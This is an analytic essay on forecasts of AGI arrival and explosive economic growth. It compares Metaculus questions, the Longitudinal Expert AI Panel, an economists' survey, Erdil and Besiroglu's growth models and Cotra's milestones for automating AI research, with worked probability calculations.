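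The discrepancy has shrunk. In February 2025 the two median dates were still 57 months apart, while the direct answer had risen to 42.2 months. By October 2026 the median dates were 38 months apart and the direct answer was 28.1 months, with quartiles of 8.5 and 117 months. The remaining ten-month difference is small compared with that range.

The growth forecasts seem to conflict more seriously. In February 2026, the median for general AI was April 2033. Adding the median delay of 4.07 years gives the spring of 2037 for a 25 percent jump in output, but the median for a 30 percent jump was October 2059. The slightly higher threshold can hardly explain the 22-year gap. Adding the medians is misleading here as well, because very long delays are more likely than very short ones and push the median of the total later. The four-year delay also presumably assumes that general AI arrives, while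 the 2059 forecast includes the chance that it never does.

Another Metaculus question, *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow*, fits the later date better. In January 2025, it showed a 60 percent chance that output would grow by at least 30 percent in one of the 15 years after human-level AI. The mean of the individual answers was 53 percent. The June 2026 forecast gave general AI a 75 percent chance by June 2041. If the 60 percent applies to that kind of AI whenever it arrives, the chance of a year with 30 percent growth by June 2056 is at least 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.45. Interpolating the direct forecast of growth gives 46 percent for the same date.

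## The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel: AGI and historical impact

The Forecasting Research Institute recruited several hundred experts and superforecasters for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) and has surveyed them in regular waves since June 2025. In the eighth wave, from April 20 to May 11, 2026, it asked them both when AGI would exist and how much AI would have changed society by 2040. Readers can therefore compare an ability milestone with an impact milestone within one panel, unlike on Metaculus, where anyone can forecast and each question attracts a different group of people.

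Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe the panel's first three waves in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. They sought prominent people whom policymakers would be likely to consult, and recruited 339 experts: 119 who work on AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. Most of the superforecasters earned that title by ranking in the top 2 percent for accuracy in one year of a US intelligence agency's forecasting tournament. Panelists spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and explained their answers in writing.

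The mix of professions seems to matter little. Murphy and colleagues found only small and rarely statistically significant differences between professions, although economists have a reputation for doubting rapid progress in AI and company employees for expecting it. The disagreement is mostly between individuals rather than between professions. On questions where panelists could express uncertainty, differences between experts accounted for 51 percent of the total variation in the forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other 49 percent.

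### What counts as AGI

The Forecasting Research Institute counts a commercially available system as AGI only if it outperforms the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 on at least 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The word "every" makes this a demanding milestone. A system that outperformed nearly all lawyers, accountants and programmers would not qualify if it met the standard on only 80 percent of a diplomat's tasks. The cost limit is much looser, since few employers would have reason to replace a worker with a system that costs five times as much.

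A footnote to the same post defines AGI differently, as arriving in the first year that a commercial system "outperforms the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". The system must beat the best human, not just the 90th percentile. But the footnote sets no cost limit, and a system could meet its definition while failing at a whole occupation. Neither definition implies the other, so the footnote's could be met earlier or later than the main text's. The forecasts below use the main text's definition.

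### From the panel's dates to 2036

The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Multiplying this by the experts' forecasts of when that would happen, assuming it does, gives about 20 percent by 2039, 40 percent by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80 percent before 2100, but their median year, under the same assumption, was 2047, three years earlier than the experts'. The experts' probability for 2036 must lie between zero and about 20 percent, and narrowing this range requires guessing how the probability rises before 2039.

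One common choice is a lognormal curve, which starts at zero, rises quickly for a time and then flattens into a long tail. It assumes that the logarithm of the waiting time follows a normal, bell-shaped distribution. The probability that AGI arrives within t years is

F(t) = Φ((ln t − μ) / σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, μ sets the typical waiting time and σ sets the spread. From the survey, it is about 13.65 years to the end of 2039 and 24.65 years to the end of 2050. The values of Φ are 0.20 and 0.40 at −0.842 and −0.253, so the calculation is:

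- σ = (ln 24.65 − ln 13.65) / (0.842 − 0.253) = 1.00
- μ = ln 24.65 + 0.253 × 1.00 = 3.46
- by the end of 2036: F(10.65) = Φ(−1.09) = 0.14
- by the end of 2035: F(9.65) = Φ(−1.19) = 0.12

This curve also comes close to the two figures that the calculation did not use:

| By the end of | From the experts' answers | Lognormal curve |
|---|---|---|
| 2035 | | 12% |
| 2036 | | 14% |
| 2039 | 20% | 20% |
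| 2050 | 40% | 40% |
| 2065 | 60% | 59% |
| 2099 | 80% | 80% |

The estimate is about 10 to 12 percent by the end of 2035 and 12 to 15 percent by the end of 2036, depending on details of the fit such as whether "by 2039" means the middle or the end of that year. These are extrapolations from the published answers, and neither the panel nor the institute has given a probability for either year. The good match in later decades only weakly supports the early part of the curve. The 2036 figure could be below ten percent only if more than half of the 20 percent fell in the three years from 2037 to 2039. That would be a sharp rise after a decade of low probability, but the published answers do not rule it out.

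Multiplying the medians adds another error, because the expert with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other. Suppose three experts put the probability of AGI before 2100 at 80, 50 and 95 percent. Assuming it happens, they put the probability that it arrives by 2039 at 10, 25 and 40 percent, in the same order. The product of the medians, 80 and 25 percent, is 20 percent. But the experts' own probabilities of AGI by 2039 are 8, 12.5 and 38 percent, so the median is 12.5 percent. Pairing the same answers differently could put the median above 20 percent. The panel's median probability of AGI by 2036 is therefore probably near 10 percent, and it could be above or below that.

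In June 2026, Metaculus forecasters put the probability of the first general AI arriving by the end of 2036 at about 62 percent, more than four times the panel's figure. The two groups are made up of different people, but they also forecast different milestones. The Metaculus milestone requires a system to pass four tests, while the panel's requires it to outperform professionals in every office job.

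### The Technological Richter Scale

The panel's impact question uses the Technological Richter Scale, which Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by how much they change society. The experts gave these average probabilities for the level AI will have reached by 2040. The figures in the first row are 100 percent minus the sum of the others.

| Level | Label | Example | Experts | Superforecasters |
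|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or below | Technology of the decade, or less | Credit cards | 30% | 34.5% |
| 8 | Technology of the century | Electricity | 35% | 34% |
| 9 | Technology of the millennium | Agriculture | 24% | 23% |
| 10 | Technology of the epoch | The rise of humans | 11% | 8.5% |

Murphy and colleagues also give the printing press and the Industrial Revolution as examples of a technology of the millennium. Level 9 or above is thus close to the original idea of transformative AI, and the experts gave it a 35 percent chance (24 + 11) by 2040. On the lognormal curve, the probability of AGI by the end of 2040 is about 22 percent.

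These two figures are compatible because a Level 9 impact doesn't require AGI. AI can have a vast impact without being general, and robots count toward that impact even though the definition of AGI leaves out physical work. A system that costs ten times as much as a human scientist would fail the institute's cost limit but could still be worth running if it found new materials or drugs.

Even if AGI always brought a Level 9 impact by 2040, it would account for at most 22 of the 35 percentage points. The other 13 would have to come through other routes in the 78 percent of cases without AGI, so the chance of such an impact in those cases would be about one in six (13/78). If AGI brought a Level 9 impact by 2040 only half of the time, that chance would have to be almost one in three.

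However, the comparison is weakened because the impact figures are means and the AGI figures are medians. If three quarters of the experts gave Level 9 or above a 20 percent chance and the rest gave it 80 percent, the mean would be 35 percent but the median only 20, slightly below the figure for AGI. So an impact milestone can be more probable than AGI, but the published numbers do not prove that the typical expert thinks it is.

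The impact question runs to the end of 2040. Spreading its probabilities evenly from the survey to that date gives about 25 percent for Level 9 (a technology of the millennium) or above by the end of 2036, and 8 percent for Level 10 (a technology of the epoch). A claim of "at least ten percent by 2036" probably agrees with the experts' average forecast for a technology of the millennium. It would disagree only if more than 70 percent of the probability they gave for 2040 fell in 2037–2040. The same claim about a technology of the epoch probably disagrees with their forecast, since they gave that level only 11 percent even by 2040.

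The institute had asked the same impact question in the summer of 2025. Sarma and colleagues note that repeated surveys of one panel can help separate real changes of mind from noise. Among the 264 participants who answered both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. This shift toward greater impact is real but modest, and much of the individual movement cancels out, since 15 percent of participants raised their forecast by more than one level and 11 percent lowered it by more than one.

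### A forecast of votes reported as a probability

The panel's best-known early result came from a question about AI capabilities at the end of 2030, which described three scenarios:

- In the *slow* scenario, AI can handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. Household robots can load a dishwasher with occasional human guidance.
- In the *moderate* scenario, AI can handle almost all freelance programming jobs of up to five days, and self-driving taxis can go anywhere a human driver can.
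- In the *rapid* scenario, no freelance programmer can outperform AI, and autonomous researchers can finish years of research in days, weeks or months.

The survey asked experts "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario at the end of 2030. The average answer was 23 percent for the rapid scenario and 28 percent for the slow one. But in the first version of their report, Murphy and colleagues described these figures as the chances that the world would most closely match each scenario.

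A share of votes can differ greatly from a probability. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 10 percent chance. If it happens, the expert expects 80 percent of panelists to recognize it. If it doesn't, one panelist in six will choose "rapid" anyway, perhaps from enthusiasm or because of a different reading of the scenario. The expected share of votes is

0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 1/6 = 0.23.

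This expert should answer 23 percent, although the probability in question is only 10 percent. Another expert might give rapid progress no chance and still answer 23 percent, because they expect almost a quarter of the panel to misjudge the situation. The best answer also depends on the scoring rule. An expert who sees a 23 percent chance that everyone votes "rapid" and a 77 percent chance that nobody does should answer 23 percent if the penalty is the squared error, but zero if it is the absolute error.

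Readers on an online forum pointed out the mistake in November 2025. Researchers at the institute replied that they had asked about votes because people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, and a vote gives a definite result for scoring the forecasts. They then corrected the report and the institute's summary of it.

The correction fixes the description but cannot establish what respondents meant. One of the panel's forecasters admitted misreading the question as being about the chance that a scenario would receive the most votes. Others may have ignored the votes and given their own probability of rapid progress. The scenario descriptions were several pages long, which made the short question at the top easy to forget.

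Critics also objected that even the slow scenario assumes considerable progress, and that respondents could not choose anything slower. One of the researchers answered that the "best matching" wording lets "slow" cover worlds with less progress than the scenario describes. That reading is fair, but under it a vote for "slow" does not imply that the respondent expects AI to do everything in the scenario.

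### Does the AGI question have the same problem?

The AGI question also depends on panelists' opinions, but it asks for the probability that more than half of them will agree. Its answer is therefore a real probability, and the majority requirement removes much of the distortion. If the expert who gives rapid progress a 10 percent chance were asked how likely a majority is to choose "rapid", the right answer would also be 10 percent, because 80 percent of panelists choose it if progress is rapid and only one in six does otherwise.

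AGI could still arrive at a different time from agreement that it has arrived. Panelists might be slow to accept that a system outperforms professionals in every occupation, because somebody would first have to test it in hundreds of them. The panel's dates would then be later than the dates it would give for AGI itself. A majority might also accept an impressive system that falls short of the written criteria, which would make the dates too early. Either error is plausible, since people already disagree about whether existing systems meet looser definitions.

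The institute plans to run the panel only through 2028, so for nearly every year up to 2100 forecasters had to imagine how a future panel would vote. Most of them probably just estimated when AGI would exist, as forecasters in the 2022 tournament presumably did when asked to predict Bostrom's opinion in 2100. That would make the answers more useful as forecasts of AGI, but less faithful to the question.

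The levels of the Technological Richter Scale are also a matter of opinion. If any respondents answered the impact question by predicting other people's votes, their answers would have the same ambiguity, and that question has no majority requirement to reduce it.

### The panel's record and its later waves

AI has already progressed faster than some of the panel's forecasts. In 2025 the median expert expected AI to score 75 percent by 2030 on FrontierMath, a set of problems that can take a mathematics doctoral student days to solve. The best score was 94 percent by September 2026, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). The median expert had also given a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although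 mathematicians have yet to validate the result.

The spring 2026 wave repeated the pattern. Its median forecasts were that by the end of 2026, AI would succeed 80 percent of the time on software tasks that take a human expert 3 to 4 hours. A model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes on this measure before the survey closed.

Todd is not a neutral judge, since he is a panelist and argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. However, other people can check the scores. If the panel has underestimated progress toward AGI as much as it underestimated progress on benchmarks, its probability for 2036 should be further above ten percent. There is less reason to raise the forecasts of economic impact, because Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on output or employment by now.

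Neither of the next two waves included further questions about AGI or the Richter scale. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers catastrophes, cybercrime and democratic backsliding. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports the tenth wave, which ran from June 16 to July 7, 2026, and included a question about growth.

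Assuming rapid AI progress by 2030, the median expert expected advanced economies to grow by 5 percent in 2050, compared with a recent average of about 2 percent. Under the same assumption, the experts gave a one-in-ten chance of growth of at least 10 percent that year. The chance of growth above 15 percent can therefore be no higher, even though the scenario has AI surpassing the best human workers by 2030. The question covers only richer countries in a single year, so the forecast does not exclude a brief boom at some other time. But these experts evidently consider a technology of the millennium compatible with growth far below any threshold for explosive growth.

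## Economists on growth after rapid AI progress

A separate survey aimed mainly at economists, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), also found modest growth forecasts for a world of rapid AI progress. Respondents estimated both how likely such progress was and how fast the US economy would grow if it happened. On average, they gave rapid progress more than a ten percent chance, but their growth forecasts for that case imply that explosive growth is very unlikely.

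The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and included 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy research, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. All but two of the economists joined as specialists in AI, growth or technological change. The questions took eight hours on average, and experts earned $100 an hour. Only about 3 percent of the invited experts finished, and the economists who did were younger and more often European than those invited. Karger and colleagues corrected for this by giving more weight to underrepresented groups, which slightly lowered the economists' growth forecasts.

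### Rapid progress by 2030

Respondents gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid scenarios like those of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by the end of 2030. For example, it can write novels good enough for a Pulitzer Prize and control robots that help in any home or factory. An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as a human, but nobody has to be using it.

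This milestone includes physical work, which the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI leaves out, and its cost limit is stricter. However, the world only has to resemble the rapid scenario more than the other two, so the milestone could be met even if AI lacked some of the listed abilities. The question was which scenario a future panel would choose most often, so the answers are probabilities, not expected vote shares.

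| Group | Rapid scenario, mean | Rapid scenario, median |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 14.0% | 10.0% |
| AI experts | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| Superforecasters | 12.6% | 10.0% |
| Public | 18.1% | 19.0% |

All four means are above ten percent, although the median economist and the median superforecaster gave exactly ten percent. These forecasts are for 2030, so the same people should give a higher probability to AI with these abilities by 2036. A claim of "at least ten percent by 2036" is therefore consistent with the typical answer in every group.

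### Growth if it happens

The growth questions covered average yearly growth in US output over 2025–2029 and over 2045–2049. The table gives each group's median forecast, first without assuming any scenario and then assuming rapid progress. The last column gives the rate that the typical respondent thought growth had only a 10 percent chance of exceeding, again assuming rapid progress.

| Group | 2025–2029, overall | 2025–2029, rapid | 2045–2049, overall | 2045–2049, rapid | 90th percentile, 2045–2049, rapid |
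|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 7.0% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 7.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 7.1% |

Economists thus expected rapid progress to add about one percentage point to annual growth, a large effect by ordinary standards. Karger and colleagues calculate that it would make the US economy 25 percent larger in 2050 than the economists' overall forecast implies. But the US economy grew by about 4 percent a year from 1951 to 1973, so even the 3.5 percent forecast under rapid progress is within historical experience. At that rate, output would double in 20 years, far more slowly than at the 30 percent that marks explosive growth.

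The survey had no question about explosive growth, but the answers imply an upper limit on the probability respondents would have given it. If the economy grew by 30 percent in one year and by 2 percent in each of the other four, average growth over the five years would be about 7 percent. Assuming rapid progress, the median economist gave growth above 7.0 percent in 2045–2049 a 10 percent chance. The chance of an explosive year in that period is therefore at most about 10 percent, unless the economy shrank or stagnated in the other years. For 2025–2029 it must be lower, because the 90th percentile for growth was only 5.5 percent. Multiplying 10 percent by the 14 percent chance of rapid progress gives an upper limit of a little over 1 percent for the chance of both rapid progress and an explosive year in 2045–2049.

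The two periods leave out 2030 to 2044, so the survey does not directly measure expectations for 2036. Someone who expected a short boom in the mid-2030s could have given the same answers as someone who expected none. But few respondents probably expected such a boom, since they predicted only slightly faster growth in both periods.

### The experts' wider range

AI experts were much less sure that growth would stay ordinary. Assuming rapid progress, a quarter of them gave a median forecast of at least 10 percent a year for 2045–2049, and a quarter put their 90th percentile at about 16 percent or higher. Both figures are well below 30 percent, but an average of 16 percent over five years could include a year of explosive growth.

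Karger and colleagues also combined each group's individual forecasts into one distribution. Assuming rapid progress, the AI experts' distribution gives about a 10 percent chance that growth averages more than 10 percent in 2045–2049. The figure is about 5 percent for economists and 6 percent for superforecasters. Without assuming a scenario, it is about 1 percent for both economists and AI experts.

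These shares are less reliable than the medians. Respondents gave only three points of their distribution, and Karger and colleagues fitted a normal curve to them. A normal curve makes extreme values very improbable, even if a respondent thought growth would either stay ordinary or explode.

They also capped the combined distributions at 10 percent growth so that a few extreme forecasts would not dominate their measure of the spread. Some respondents entered higher numbers, so the cap reduces the measured spread, but it does not change the medians in the table.

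### Disagreement about AI or about the economy

An economist who expects faster growth than a colleague might expect better AI, or might expect the same AI to have a larger effect. In a 2025 analysis, Cunningham argued that forecasters differ mainly in how fast they expect AI to improve. Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting the variance of the economists' growth forecasts, a measure of their total spread, into parts:

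- Each forecaster's own uncertainty made up about 84 percent of the variance for 2025–2029 and 80 percent for 2045–2049.
- Disagreement about growth within a given scenario made up 16 and 19 percent.
- Disagreement about how likely the scenarios are made up only 0.3 percent in both periods.

Economists disagreed far more about the effects of AI than about its progress, although most of the spread in their forecasts came from each economist's own stated uncertainty.

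The last figure is small partly because economists expected rapid AI progress to have a small effect on growth. A quarter of them gave the rapid scenario a probability of 6.7 percent or less, and a quarter gave it 20 percent or more, a difference of at least 13.3 points. If rapid progress adds one percentage point to growth, that difference changes expected growth by 0.133 × 1 = 0.13 points. But if rapid progress raised growth from 2.5 to 30 percent, it would change expected growth by 0.133 × 27.5 = 3.7 points. Among people who think rapid progress would cause explosive growth, disagreement about its probability could therefore lead to very different growth forecasts.

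Some of the disagreement about effects may also come from different assumptions about AI progress. In their written explanations, respondents who departed from the scenario descriptions usually assumed faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics, so their growth forecasts are for a world where machines can do less physical work than in the rapid scenario. Karger and colleagues think this had a limited effect. They also suggest that respondents may have stayed too close to past growth rates because the survey displayed those rates prominently next to the question.

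The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel answered a shorter version of the same survey in February 2026. Its median economist gave the rapid scenario a 20 percent probability, twice the median in the full survey, but made nearly the same growth forecasts for that scenario, at 3.0 percent in 2025–2029 and 4.0 percent in 2045–2049. The two groups of economists differ, so the higher probability may not reflect a change of mind.

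### Why economists expect a modest effect

Economists most often explained their answers by saying that new technology spreads slowly and unevenly. They pointed to electricity, cars and personal computers, which raised productivity only decades after they first appeared. Their other forecasts are consistent with this. Assuming rapid progress, in which AI is better than humans at most tasks by 2030, the median economist expected workers to use generative AI in 24 percent of working hours in 2030 and 62 percent in 2050.

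Economists also expected many people to keep working. Assuming rapid progress, their median forecast was that 55 percent of adults would be in the labor force in 2050, down from 62 percent today. Karger and colleagues estimate that AI would account for about 10 million lost jobs, which would be a serious disruption but far from replacing human labor.

Some respondents emphasized physical limits. One economist wrote that companies would first have to build power plants and robots, and others mentioned shortages of chips and data centers. Some cited problems unrelated to AI that could offset its benefits, such as trade wars, climate change and an aging population. A few considered whether very capable AI could itself reduce growth, for instance by causing social unrest.

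### The case for explosive growth

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reach a very different conclusion in *Explosive growth from AI automation*. They consider explosive growth by 2100 about as likely as not if AI can do nearly all the work in the economy, and they call any probability under 20 percent unreasonably low. Their introduction also gives about even odds that widespread automation and explosive growth will both happen this century. If both figures were exactly 50 percent, AGI this century would be certain, so they are best read as rough.

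Their main argument is that AI would remove a limit on investment. Companies can use their profits to buy more machines, but they cannot use them to increase the number of people. If AI can do people's work, they can buy more workers too. A simple model makes the consequence precise:

Y = A × K<sup>β</sup>

Here Y is output, A is the level of technology, and K is everything that investment can increase. The exponent β determines how much output rises when K increases. If β is 1, doubling K doubles output.

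Investment also pays for research, which raises A, but new ideas become harder to find as technology advances. US data suggest that doubling research investment eventually raises technology by a factor of about 2<sup>0.32</sup>, or 1.25. Suppose a country doubles its investment in both research and K:

- If K includes only machines and buildings, β is roughly 0.3, and output rises by a factor of 2<sup>0.3 + 0.32</sup>, or about 1.5.
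- If K also includes AI workers, β could be close to 1, and output rises by a factor of 2<sup>1 + 0.32</sup>, or about 2.5.

In the first case, output rises by less than investment, so the process slows down. In the second, output more than doubles, which funds more than twice the investment, so growth keeps accelerating. In the model, this acceleration happens whenever β + 0.32 is greater than 1, so β has to exceed only 0.68.

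This shows that growth would speed up, but not that it would reach 30 percent a year before something else stopped it. Erdil and Besiroglu also admit that economists have never been able to test such models in an economy where machines can replace every worker.

Their second argument needs no improvement in technology. If an AI worker costs little enough, the economy can grow quickly just by making more of them. In a model based on the US economy, growth exceeds 30 percent a year when the cost of the computing hardware for one AI worker, c, satisfies

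c ≤ s<sup>10/7</sup> × $150,000,

where s is the share of output that the country invests. Erdil and Besiroglu assume that AI would need as much computing power as a human brain, which they put at 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. The hardware for one worker would then cost about $15,000 at 2023 prices, and an investment share of 20 percent would be enough. Many Western countries have saved that much.

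This result depends heavily on the estimate of the brain's computing power. At 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second, the hardware would cost $150,000, and the country would have to invest its entire output. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, who gave transformative AGI by 2043 a 0.4 percent chance, used at least 10<sup>20</sup>, which in this model comes to at least $1.5 billion per worker. Better hardware and software could reduce these costs, but the $15,000 doesn't cover a robot body, and enormous demand for chips would probably raise their price.

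### How far a few slow tasks can hold back growth

Tasks that still require people can limit the whole economy. Philippe Aghion and his coauthors used a model to show that growth can stay limited even when automation is nearly complete. Erdil and Besiroglu argue, as their third point, that partial automation could still raise output enormously, though perhaps only once.

Suppose that machines do 90 percent of tasks at almost no cost and people do the other 10 percent. Everyone who worked on the automated tasks can move to the remaining ones, which then get ten times as much labor as before. Even if every product needs all the tasks in fixed proportions, output can rise tenfold. If producers can partly replace the scarce human tasks with cheap automated ones, it can rise further. The formula for the increase is

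f<sup>(1 − ρ)/ρ</sup>,

where f is the share of tasks that people still do, and ρ is a negative number that measures how well tasks can replace one another. The further ρ is below zero, the harder it is to replace them. Whether the increase counts as explosive growth depends on how long it takes. The last column of the table gives the longest transition over which growth would still average 30 percent a year.

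| Tasks left to people | ρ | Increase in output | Longest transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −1 | 100-fold | 17.6 years |
| 10% | −2 | 32-fold | 13.2 years |
| 25% | −1 | 16-fold | 10.6 years |
| 25% | −2 | 8-fold | 7.9 years |
| 50% | −2 | 2.8-fold | 4.0 years |

Erdil and Besiroglu consider values of ρ as low as −2 pessimistic. They base this judgment on estimates of how easily US companies replace labor with capital, which may not apply to an economy in which AI does most of the work. The formula also assumes unlimited machine labor for the automated tasks. They calculate that the world's computing hardware in 2023 could have run at most 100 million human-equivalent workers, so producers would have to make far more chips before output could rise this much.

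People may remain necessary for several reasons. Customers might want a human therapist or teacher, just as chess fans still watch human players although computers play better. Companies might need people to check the work of AI systems that make mistakes or pursue the wrong goals. Laws might require human supervision in courts and hospitals. All of these increase f, so they have much the same effect on growth as tasks that machines cannot do.

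A lasting preference for human services could also limit measured output, but Erdil and Besiroglu point out that military power, energy use and chip production could still grow explosively.

### Delays that matter for 2036

Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine objections and call each unlikely or very unlikely to prevent explosive growth. Even so, if only five of the nine each had an independent 15 percent chance of being right, the chance that at least one was right would be 56 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that the true figure is lower because the objections are related. If AI turns out to be very good at solving problems, it will probably get around several bottlenecks at once.

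However, their deadline is 2100. A 15-year delay in explosive growth hardly changes the probability that it happens by then, but can eliminate nearly all of the probability that it happens by 2036.

Physical capital, such as factories, power plants and robots, takes time to build, and growth of 30 percent a year would require the stock of it to grow at about the same rate. China's economy has sustained growth of about 10 percent a year and has reached about 15 percent in single years. Erdil and Besiroglu think AI could help achieve twice that. Land and sunlight would not run out soon, since people have built on only about 1.5 percent of habitable land and use a tiny fraction of the solar energy that reaches the Earth. But these figures don't show how quickly people could use the rest.

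Automation might also advance slowly because some tasks need far more computing power or data than others. If output increased 10,000-fold over 80 years, growth would average only 12 percent a year. Erdil and Besiroglu think even a slow transition would take no more than 30 to 40 years, which would raise the average to between 26 and 36 percent. But they expect growth to be concentrated near the end, when the last human tasks are automated and no longer hold back the others. If a 30-year transition began in 2027, growth could still look fairly ordinary in 2036.

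Governments could also slow the process by restricting large training runs or banning AI from certain jobs. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that such rules would last for decades, because the economic and military rewards for breaking them would be large. From the 1780s to the 1840s, Britain tried to stop skilled workers and textile machines from leaving the country, but smugglers took them abroad. This is better evidence that a permanent ban would fail than that a ten-year delay would, and a ten-year delay would be enough to affect a forecast for 2036.

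Much of the disagreement with the economists remains even without a deadline in the 2030s. They expected growth of only 3.5 percent in 2045–2049, even in a rapid scenario where AI had surpassed humans at most tasks at least 15 years earlier. Their median forecast also implies a probability of explosive growth well below 20 percent, the lowest figure Erdil and Besiroglu consider reasonable. The economists' scenario assumes somewhat less than AI that can do nearly all work, and their forecast covers five years rather than the whole century. These differences seem too small to explain the gap, so most of it is probably disagreement about economics.

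### From AGI to explosive growth by 2036

A simple calculation shows how a forecast for AGI translates into one for growth. Suppose AGI has a 3 percent chance of arriving at the end of each year from 2027 to 2036, or 30 percent in all. Let q be the probability that explosive growth ever follows, and let τ be the average delay in years when it does. With an exponential delay, growth is equally likely to take off in any year, provided it hasn't already done so. The probability that the delay is at most t years is then

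1 − e<sup>−t/τ</sup>.

If AGI arrives at the end of 2027, nine years remain until the end of 2036. With an average delay of ten years, the chance that nine years are enough is 1 − e<sup>−0.9</sup>, or 59 percent. If AGI arrives at the end of 2035, only one year remains, and the chance falls to about 10 percent. Adding up all ten possible arrival years gives the probability of explosive growth by the end of 2036:

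P = 0.03 × q × [(1 − e<sup>−9/τ</sup>) + (1 − e<sup>−8/τ</sup>) + … + (1 − e<sup>−0/τ</sup>)]

For an average delay of ten years, the sum in brackets is 3.36. If explosive growth follows AGI half of the time, the result is 0.03 × 0.5 × 3.36 ≈ 5 percent. For an average delay of four years, the sum is 5.85, and if explosive growth follows nine times out of ten, the result is 0.03 × 0.9 × 5.85 ≈ 16 percent. The table adds other combinations, including the 20 percent that Erdil and Besiroglu treat as a lower limit.

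| Chance that explosive growth ever follows AGI | Average delay of 4 years | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.5% | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 8.8% | 5.0% | 2.9% |
| 90% | 15.8% | 9.1% | 5.2% |

All nine combinations in this table use a 30 percent chance of AGI by 2036, but only one gives explosive growth more than a ten percent chance by that year. To reach ten percent, q, the probability that explosive growth follows AGI, must be at least 57 percent if the average delay is four years and 99 percent if it is ten. Someone who puts q at 50 percent would need to expect an average delay of less than three years.

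Metaculus forecasters expect a median delay of four years between AGI and a jump in output. If the delay is exponentially distributed, its mean is nearly six years. An exponential distribution also favors early growth, since it allows growth to take off immediately after AGI arrives, before anyone has had time to build factories. If the delay were always ten years, AGI at the end of 2027 would lead to explosive growth only at the end of 2037, and the probability of explosive growth by 2036 would be zero.

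## Forecasters of automated AI research

A company could automate its AI research years before the economy grew any faster. Several forecasters have published numerical estimates for more than one step between these milestones. They include Ajeya Cotra, the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, and Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project. They expect most of the steps within about ten years, so the choice of milestone changes their probabilities most when the deadline is near.

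### Cotra's stages in research and production

Cotra's stages of adequacy, parity and supremacy are defined by what a sector would lose without its humans. Farming has not reached even adequacy. Without modern machines, harvests would probably fall by well over 90 percent, but without people they would fall by 100 percent, because the machines would stand idle. The two losses can add up to more than 100 percent because people and machines depend on each other. Chess has reached supremacy, because a computer playing alone wins more games per dollar than one with a human partner.

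Planned Obsolescence applies the three stages to AI research and to AI production, which gives six milestones. AI production covers everything that goes into building and running AI systems, such as chip factories, the companies that equip them, and power plants.

In early 2026 Cotra thought that AI research had probably not reached adequacy. She expected that if AI agents replaced all the human researchers, the agents would get stuck and progress would stop within weeks. She was not certain, because tens of thousands of agents might slowly make some progress while writing huge amounts of bad code. Nobody would hand research over to agents that could barely manage it, so it will be hard to recognize when AI research reaches adequacy.

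Cotra expected adequacy in AI research within a couple of years, parity a couple of years later, and supremacy within another year. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE means software engineering), Greenblatt quotes her medians as early 2030 for parity in AI research and mid-2032 for parity in AI production.

As she warned, changing the definition can double or triple a short forecast. By these dates, adequacy in research was about two years away in early 2026, parity in research about four, and parity in production a little over six.

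### Three probabilities for the end of 2026

At the start of 2026, Cotra also estimated the chances of several extreme milestones by December 31 of that year, as Planned Obsolescence records:

- **Near-full automation of AI research: 10 percent.** This is her test of firing the leading company's technical staff, with a slowdown of less than 25 percent. Cotra considers it somewhat beyond parity. She pictured humans setting broad goals that would take a team years, and thousands of AI agents running the experiments.
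- **Top-human-expert-dominating AI: 5 percent.** In every field, a single system is more successful at large, long-running projects than the best human specialist, at comparable speed and cost. It would have to be better than Einstein at physics and better than Kissinger at statecraft.
- **Self-sufficient AI: 2.5 percent.** If all humans died, a set of AI systems and the infrastructure they run on could survive and keep growing indefinitely.

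A claim of "at least ten percent by the end of 2026" was barely consistent with her forecast for automated research and inconsistent with the other two.

The ratios between these numbers also show how fast she thought one step could follow another. Her main route to AI that dominates top experts began with automated research in mid-2026. If every case took that route, then given automated research by the end of the year, the chance of expert-dominating AI by the same date was 0.05 / 0.10, or one half. Since research might not be automated until December, she must have thought the next step could take only months.

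Self-sufficient AI was again half as likely. Cotra imagined that expert-level AI would quickly work out how to run industry with the roughly 10,000 humanoid robots that companies were making, or with other existing machines. These short delays apply to cases where research is automated unusually early. Her median dates for parity in research and in production are more than two years apart.

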